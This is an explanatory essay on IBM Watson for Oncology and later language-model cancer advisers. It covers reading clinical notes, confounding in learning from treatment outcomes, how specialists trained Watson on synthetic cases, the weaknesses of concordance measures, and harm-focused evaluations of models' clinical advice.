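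IBM was right about the audit, but the F1 of 63–65% came from the project's own team. The audit also recorded that MD Anderson had moved to a new record system and nobody had updated the adviser to work with it, so it could use only outdated patient data.

### Typing the data in

Hospitals that bought IBM's other cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, could avoid much of the reading problem by having a person read the records and enter the data. Linking the product to a hospital's records was expensive, and hospitals without a link had to type in more of the patient information. Scientific American reports that a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida spent about 90 minutes a week entering data. IBM said the product could extract and summarize substantial text from records, but a clinician had to verify the result.

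Manual data entry had contributed to the failure of earlier medical programs. The NIST slides cite MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics and did better than most specialists in a test. Hospitals never adopted it, largely because they lacked access to it and because doctors needed more than 30 minutes to enter a case. The slides list difficult data entry among the reasons doctors rarely used diagnostic software, and Watson's ability to process ordinary language was supposed to remove that difficulty. Manual entry also left the hardest part of the work to the nurse, who had to decide which of several conflicting notes was right.

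### Language models on real notes

Large language models now read these notes much better. *HARMON-E* (Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues, 2025) used them to extract 103 kinds of information from more than 400,000 notes and scanned reports on 2,250 cancer patients. The average F1 was 93%, and it was above 95% for important items such as medications and biomarkers (measurable signs, such as gene mutations, that help guide treatment).

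Gupta and colleagues' system first retrieves the passages relevant to one kind of fact, such as medications. A language model turns these into structured entries, and a further stage merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. They illustrate the benefit with an invented patient whose treatment plan runs until September 17, 2020. Other notes record inflammation of the lungs and the number of treatment cycles the patient completed. The system uses these notes to derive the actual end date, December 12, 2019. An older program would probably have copied the planned date because that date appears next to the treatment.

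Professional abstractors, who extract such data by hand, accepted 94% of the system's entries without changes. This result is encouraging, but people may approve an answer on the screen more readily than they would reach it themselves, and most of the paper's authors work for two companies, Triomics and Ontada. The headline results didn't score abbreviations separately, but cancer notes contain so many that a system that often misread them could hardly have reached 93%.

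Timelines have been harder to reconstruct. Yao and colleagues worked on data from a 2024 competition in which programs had to reconstruct the chemotherapy histories of patients with breast cancer, ovarian cancer or melanoma. In one version of the task, the organizers supplied every mention of a drug and a date, and the program only had to connect them. The best team reached an F1 of 90%, which Yao and colleagues later raised to 93%. In the other version, programs had to find the mentions themselves in the raw notes, and the best score was 70%. The added step therefore lowered the best score in the competition by about 20 points, because errors compounded as they did in WatsonPaths.

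Even when every mention was found, the notes could conflict. Yao and colleagues describe how a doctor may discuss ending a treatment because of side effects while another note calls for three more cycles. Their program labelled whether a drug began or ended on a date, then applied rules to settle conflicts. WatsonPaths' single label couldn't distinguish beginning a drug from ending it.

The best systems in the competition were smaller language models trained specifically for the task. The general-purpose models that Yao and colleagues tried, including Llama 3.1, reached at most 77% on the easier version. Those models are now well behind the best available, and they were given only one sentence at a time, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole record. For another round in 2025, Jain, Coffee and colleagues combined smaller models with large ones (*Team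 UAB at Chemotherapy Timelines 2025*).

The notes that Gupta and colleagues used were also inconsistent, repetitive and contradictory, yet their system could extract most of what it needed. This suggests that Chin's explanation is incomplete. Messy records made the task hard, but the methods of the 2010s were a large part of the reason Watson couldn't do it.

Better reading, however, doesn't correct a wrong or incomplete record. Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*, found persistent concerns about the accuracy and completeness of problem lists, and about who is responsible for them. If nobody recorded that a patient stopped taking a drug, a language model is no more likely than Watson was to find the date they stopped.

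## Learning which treatment to recommend, and checking the advice

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show which treatment would have been best. A quiz clue has a known answer, but a patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment they received. If a man with lung cancer took carboplatin and lived for 14 months, nobody can check whether he would have lived for 20 months or eight on another drug.

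To train a system to recommend treatments using labelled examples, as with DeepQA, developers had to decide what makes a treatment "correct". They could base the labels on patients' outcomes, published guidelines or experts' choices, and the system would learn something different from each.

### Three possible answer keys

A system that learned from outcomes could in principle discover which treatments keep patients alive, even where experts are mistaken. The difficulty is that doctors don't assign treatments at random. They often reserve a harsher drug for patients who are fit enough to tolerate it, and those patients would probably live longer on any drug. These invented figures show how many patients were alive after two years:

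| Patients | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 56 of 80 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Frail | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 62 of 100 (62%) | 47 of 100 (47%) |

Drug B did better among fit patients and among frail ones, but drug A looks better overall because most of the people who took it were fit. A system trained on the bottom row would recommend the worse drug. The remedy is to compare the drugs within each group $z$ and then weight each group by its share of all patients:

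$$P(\text{alive if given } A) = \sum_z P(\text{alive} \mid A, z)\,P(z)$$

Half of these patients are fit and half are frail, so drug A's adjusted survival is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, and drug B's is 57.5%. The adjustment works only if the record shows who was frail. If the doctors judged this by watching patients walk into the room and never wrote it down, no calculation can recover it. A randomized trial avoids the problem because chance decides who gets which drug.

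Adjustment also needs a lot of patients. Lynda Chin of the MD Anderson project told reporters that Watson had no network of hospitals to supply them. She said in the Scientific American article that even 10,000 lung cancer patients is "still not a very big number". Dividing them by four stages, ten genetic profiles and three levels of fitness would give 120 groups of about 83 people. If doctors had used four treatments equally in each group, about 21 people per group would have received each one. With so few people, survival would typically differ by some 15 percentage points between two equally good treatments through chance alone. Ferrucci and Brown had warned of this kind of data shortage in *AdaptWatson*.

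Guidelines avoid much of this work because panels of specialists have already weighed the trials. Developers can write them directly into a decision tree, without machine learning. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies of decision trees. In seven, the program agreed with the hospital's cancer team in at least 81% of cases. But guidelines don't cover every patient. In 92% of the cases where one Dutch program for colorectal cancer disagreed with doctors, the guideline had no recommendation.

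Experts can fill such gaps because they have to choose a treatment for every patient. A system that learns from their choices will also imitate their habits and mistakes. It can't discover that an expert is wrong, because it is trained with the expert's choice as the correct answer.

### How specialists trained Watson for Oncology

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what information Watson for Oncology needed about a patient and what it should recommend. The system sorted treatments into "recommended" (shown in green), "for consideration" (orange) and "not recommended" (red). *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that the developers ran more than 550 test cases for breast cancer. The hospital's experts scored the treatment options it produced, and the developers used the scores to adjust the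 system.

In a September 2017 article, the health news outlet STAT described a training session for bladder cancer that its reporters had watched. Five IBM engineers met with a surgeon, a radiation oncologist and a specialist in drug treatment. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon said that this seldom cured such patients and that he had not seen it improve survival. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The group had to assign the treatments colors, with green for recommended, even though Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said, "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence."

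The team planned to add real cases from the hospital in later sessions, but to reinforce the doctors' preferences. The training didn't use data on whether those patients survived. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this approach "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it by arguing that the hospital's vast experience was the next best thing to randomized trials. That is a reasonable argument for consulting its doctors, especially on rare cancers, but experience is hard to learn from without a comparison group, for the same reason that the bottom row of the table above is misleading.

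Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from its training by the New York doctors. It searched the medical literature for studies to accompany them, whereas DeepQA had searched for the answers themselves. The studies didn't always support the recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, said Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, though he normally used taxanes only when it had. The study Watson displayed in support showed that the drug worked in patients whose cancer *had* spread to the nodes. The doctors may have had a good reason for the advice, but the study didn't provide one, and Watson couldn't explain the recommendation.

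### Synthetic cases

The training set was small. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that Andrew Norden, a senior physician at IBM Watson Health, presented to colleagues in mid-2017. They list the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. The cases were synthetic, describing hypothetical patients devised by the hospital's doctors. One or two doctors trained the system for each cancer, and according to the slides, IBM had set the number of cases "without statistical input".

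The *Jeopardy!* team's rule was to have about ten training questions per feature, so 106 cases would support about 11 features. Doctors had to enter at least that many facts about a patient into Watson for Oncology. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) lists a dozen, including age, stage, earlier chemotherapy and several genetic markers. The comparison is rough because IBM kept the system's scoring method confidential.

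The slides also described a case in which Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients who are already bleeding seriously. A small training set could explain such an error. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so a system trained on a few hundred cases will miss many rare but dangerous combinations unless someone also writes rules for them.

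Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the bevacizumab advice came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. The slides don't mention any harm to patients. Testing is meant to find such errors, but IBM was already selling the product by then. According to the slides, both customers and IBM's specialists had found "multiple examples" of unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

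The hospital said its developers had started with historical cases, but these showed how doctors used to treat cancer and did not necessarily reflect the newest standards. It said synthetic cases also let the doctors include a wider range of treatments. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher in medical informatics, said he would want evidence that the synthetic cases represented anything realistic.

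Synthetic cases go out of date, just as the hospital said old cases do. When standards changed, the trainers had to add new literature and new cases, and Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said the system "doesn't turn around on a dime". Wu and colleagues describe this effect in a South Korean study of colorectal cancer. After national insurance began to cover biologic drugs (medicines made using living cells), doctors adopted them, but Watson still favored older chemotherapy. In patients whose cancer had spread, its agreement with the doctors fell from 64.2% to 20.3%. IBM told STAT that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year, some of which added national guidelines.

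### Measuring agreement

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched what a hospital's doctors chose. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. For example, if the doctors' choices for ten patients include five in Watson's green group, three in its orange group ("for consideration"), one in its red group and one that Watson doesn't list, concordance is 50% counting only green and 80% counting orange too. A program could reach 100% on the looser measure by marking every possible treatment "for consideration", which would be useless to a doctor.

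*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients. Watson's concordance with doctors was 52.7% counting only "recommended" treatments and 81.5% counting "for consideration" treatments as well, but one large study lacked the data for the second calculation. For the 1,738 patients with complete data, the rates were 55.2% and 84.1%. Watson advised against the doctors' choice in 9.6% of these cases and didn't offer it in 6.3%.

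The difference between the two measures varied among hospitals. The table includes two studies of stomach cancer, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) and *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

| Study | Cancer and country | Patients | "Recommended" only | With "for consideration" |
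|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Colorectal, South Korea | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Choi and colleagues | Stomach, South Korea | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Tian and colleagues | Stomach, China | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| McNamara and colleagues | Breast, United States | 88 | 78.5% | 87.9% |

Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and report concordance with doctors ranging from 23.2%, among 95 breast cancer patients, to 95.83%, among 24 ovarian cancer patients. Both groups were small. The study of the ovarian cancer patients also included 42 stomach cancer patients, for whom concordance was only 11.9%. Doctors at one Danish hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that included the cancer department, told STAT that Watson put too much weight on American studies.

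Many disagreements between Watson and doctors had little to do with the quality of Watson's reasoning. Chinese doctors often treated stomach cancer with a drug combination called SOX, which Watson didn't offer. Tian and colleagues calculated that adding it would have raised concordance from 54.5% to 77.9%. In other cases, patients couldn't get the drug Watson recommended because their country hadn't approved it or their insurance didn't cover it, and some patients preferred to join a clinical trial.

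Other disagreements exposed gaps in Watson's advice. One of Choi and colleagues' patients had responded well to a chemotherapy combination before the cancer returned. The doctors chose it again, but Watson recommended a different treatment. Zhou and colleagues describe a colon cancer patient whose blood test suggested poor kidney function, which led Watson to rule out a standard treatment. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later, and gave the treatment because the result had improved. Watson also recommended chemotherapy and radiation for a lung cancer patient with active tuberculosis. This could have spread the infection rapidly, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

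Concordance did not vary consistently with stage of disease. Zhou and colleagues found higher concordance in earlier breast and colorectal cancers than in the most advanced ones. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, pooled 18 studies, most of them on Watson, and found nearly equal concordance overall, at 72.7% for stages I and II and 73.4% for stages III and IV. For breast cancer, they found higher concordance in the later stages. Such inconsistency would be expected if concordance depended mainly on which drugs and customs differed between New York and each hospital.

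### Why agreement doesn't show benefit

If Watson and the doctors choose the same treatment, the patient gets what they would have received without Watson. Watson may save time or reassure the doctors, but it can improve the choice of treatment only when it disagrees with them and is right. Concordance studies count every disagreement against Watson without finding out who was right. They also count agreement as a success when both are wrong.

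Norden acknowledged in his slides that IBM's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Vincent The, whose Dutch company was helping to introduce Watson in the Netherlands, told STAT that concordance didn't interest them and that they wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

A few studies also looked at survival. In Tian and colleagues' study, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for stage. It doesn't necessarily mean that Watson's advice was better, because the doctors had chosen every treatment without it and could have departed from standard care for reasons that the data didn't capture.

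A much larger study of language models shows that such a comparison can mislead. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 and early 2025 to choose treatments for 13,614 South Korean patients with liver cancer. The models' choices matched the treatment patients had received in 27% to 33% of cases. In early disease, patients whose treatment matched the advice of ChatGPT 4o, one of the three, had a 26% lower death rate after adjustment than patients whose treatment did not. In advanced disease, the death rate was 65% higher among patients whose treatment matched.

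Yang and colleagues trace this reversal to the patients' livers. The models focused on the tumor, while doctors gave more weight to how well the liver still worked. In early disease, the models often recommended surgery, but doctors avoided it in patients with weak livers, so the patients whose treatment matched the recommendation were healthier. In advanced disease, the models often recommended drugs or comfort care, but doctors treated the tumor directly in patients with stronger livers, so the patients whose treatment matched were sicker. Agreement with the model therefore partly reflected how healthy a patient was. The reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for the health data they had.

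### Where specialists are scarce

The strongest argument for using Watson for Oncology was in hospitals without cancer specialists. Scientific American describes one such hospital in Mongolia's capital, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Without Watson, generalists with little or no cancer training would have chosen the treatment. Advice from New York specialists could plausibly have been much better, even if it didn't always suit local conditions. But nobody reported how the patients fared, and the favorable account came from a manager whose company owned most of the hospital.

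McNamara and colleagues tested a similar idea in New Jersey, using a version of Watson that also showed how doctors elsewhere had treated similar patients. Cancer doctors who didn't specialize in breast cancer chose a treatment that Watson rated green or orange in 75.5% of cases before seeing its advice and 95.3% afterward. The rate for breast cancer specialists barely changed, from 89.7% to 88.5%.

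The study, some of whose authors worked for IBM, used Watson's own ratings as the ground truth, so a doctor who followed bad advice would have counted as improving. The specialists had mostly agreed with Watson before they saw its advice, so doctors who moved toward Watson usually moved toward the specialists too, which gives the result some independent support. A hospital may not have needed Watson for this, since a decision tree based on guidelines might have done the same for common cases.

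Memorial Sloan Kettering responded to worries about unsafe advice by saying that the treating doctor makes the final decision. That safeguard is weakest for doctors with little cancer expertise, whom the product could have helped most. An oncologist would probably notice a recommendation to give bevacizumab to a bleeding patient, but a generalist who had never prescribed the drug might not.

### Testing language models' advice

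Studies of language models have often repeated the concordance design. Of the 15 such studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 had 100 patients or fewer. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) had 300 patients, but it still uses the decisions of a hospital's cancer team as the reference standard.

A better test is whether the advice improves the decision. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), a hospital team first decided how to treat each of 17 patients, then saw recommendations from two small language models and could revise its decisions. The advice substantially improved one decision by pointing out a follow-up examination that nobody had done. With only 17 patients, the true rate of such improvements could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. But this design counts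 it as a success when a model points out something the doctors missed, while a concordance study would count it as an error.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured potential harm instead of agreement. They used 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists in ten fields. For each case they listed dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated every action from 1 (severely harmful) to 9 (severely harmful to omit). A plan could therefore differ from the original specialist's and still score well, and dangerous errors counted more than trivial ones.

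The 24 main systems tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The lowest error rates came from clinical tools that search medical references and use a language model to write an answer from what they find. Retrieval, the core of DeepQA, is evidently still useful when a more capable system interprets the results.

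The team also ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those using conventional resources but worse than leading models working alone, partly because they left out many of the model's good suggestions. The ratings were still expert opinions, mostly from specialists at academic hospitals, so local custom could affect them as it did Watson's training. Because the study scored written plans, it doesn't show whether patients would have lived longer or suffered less.
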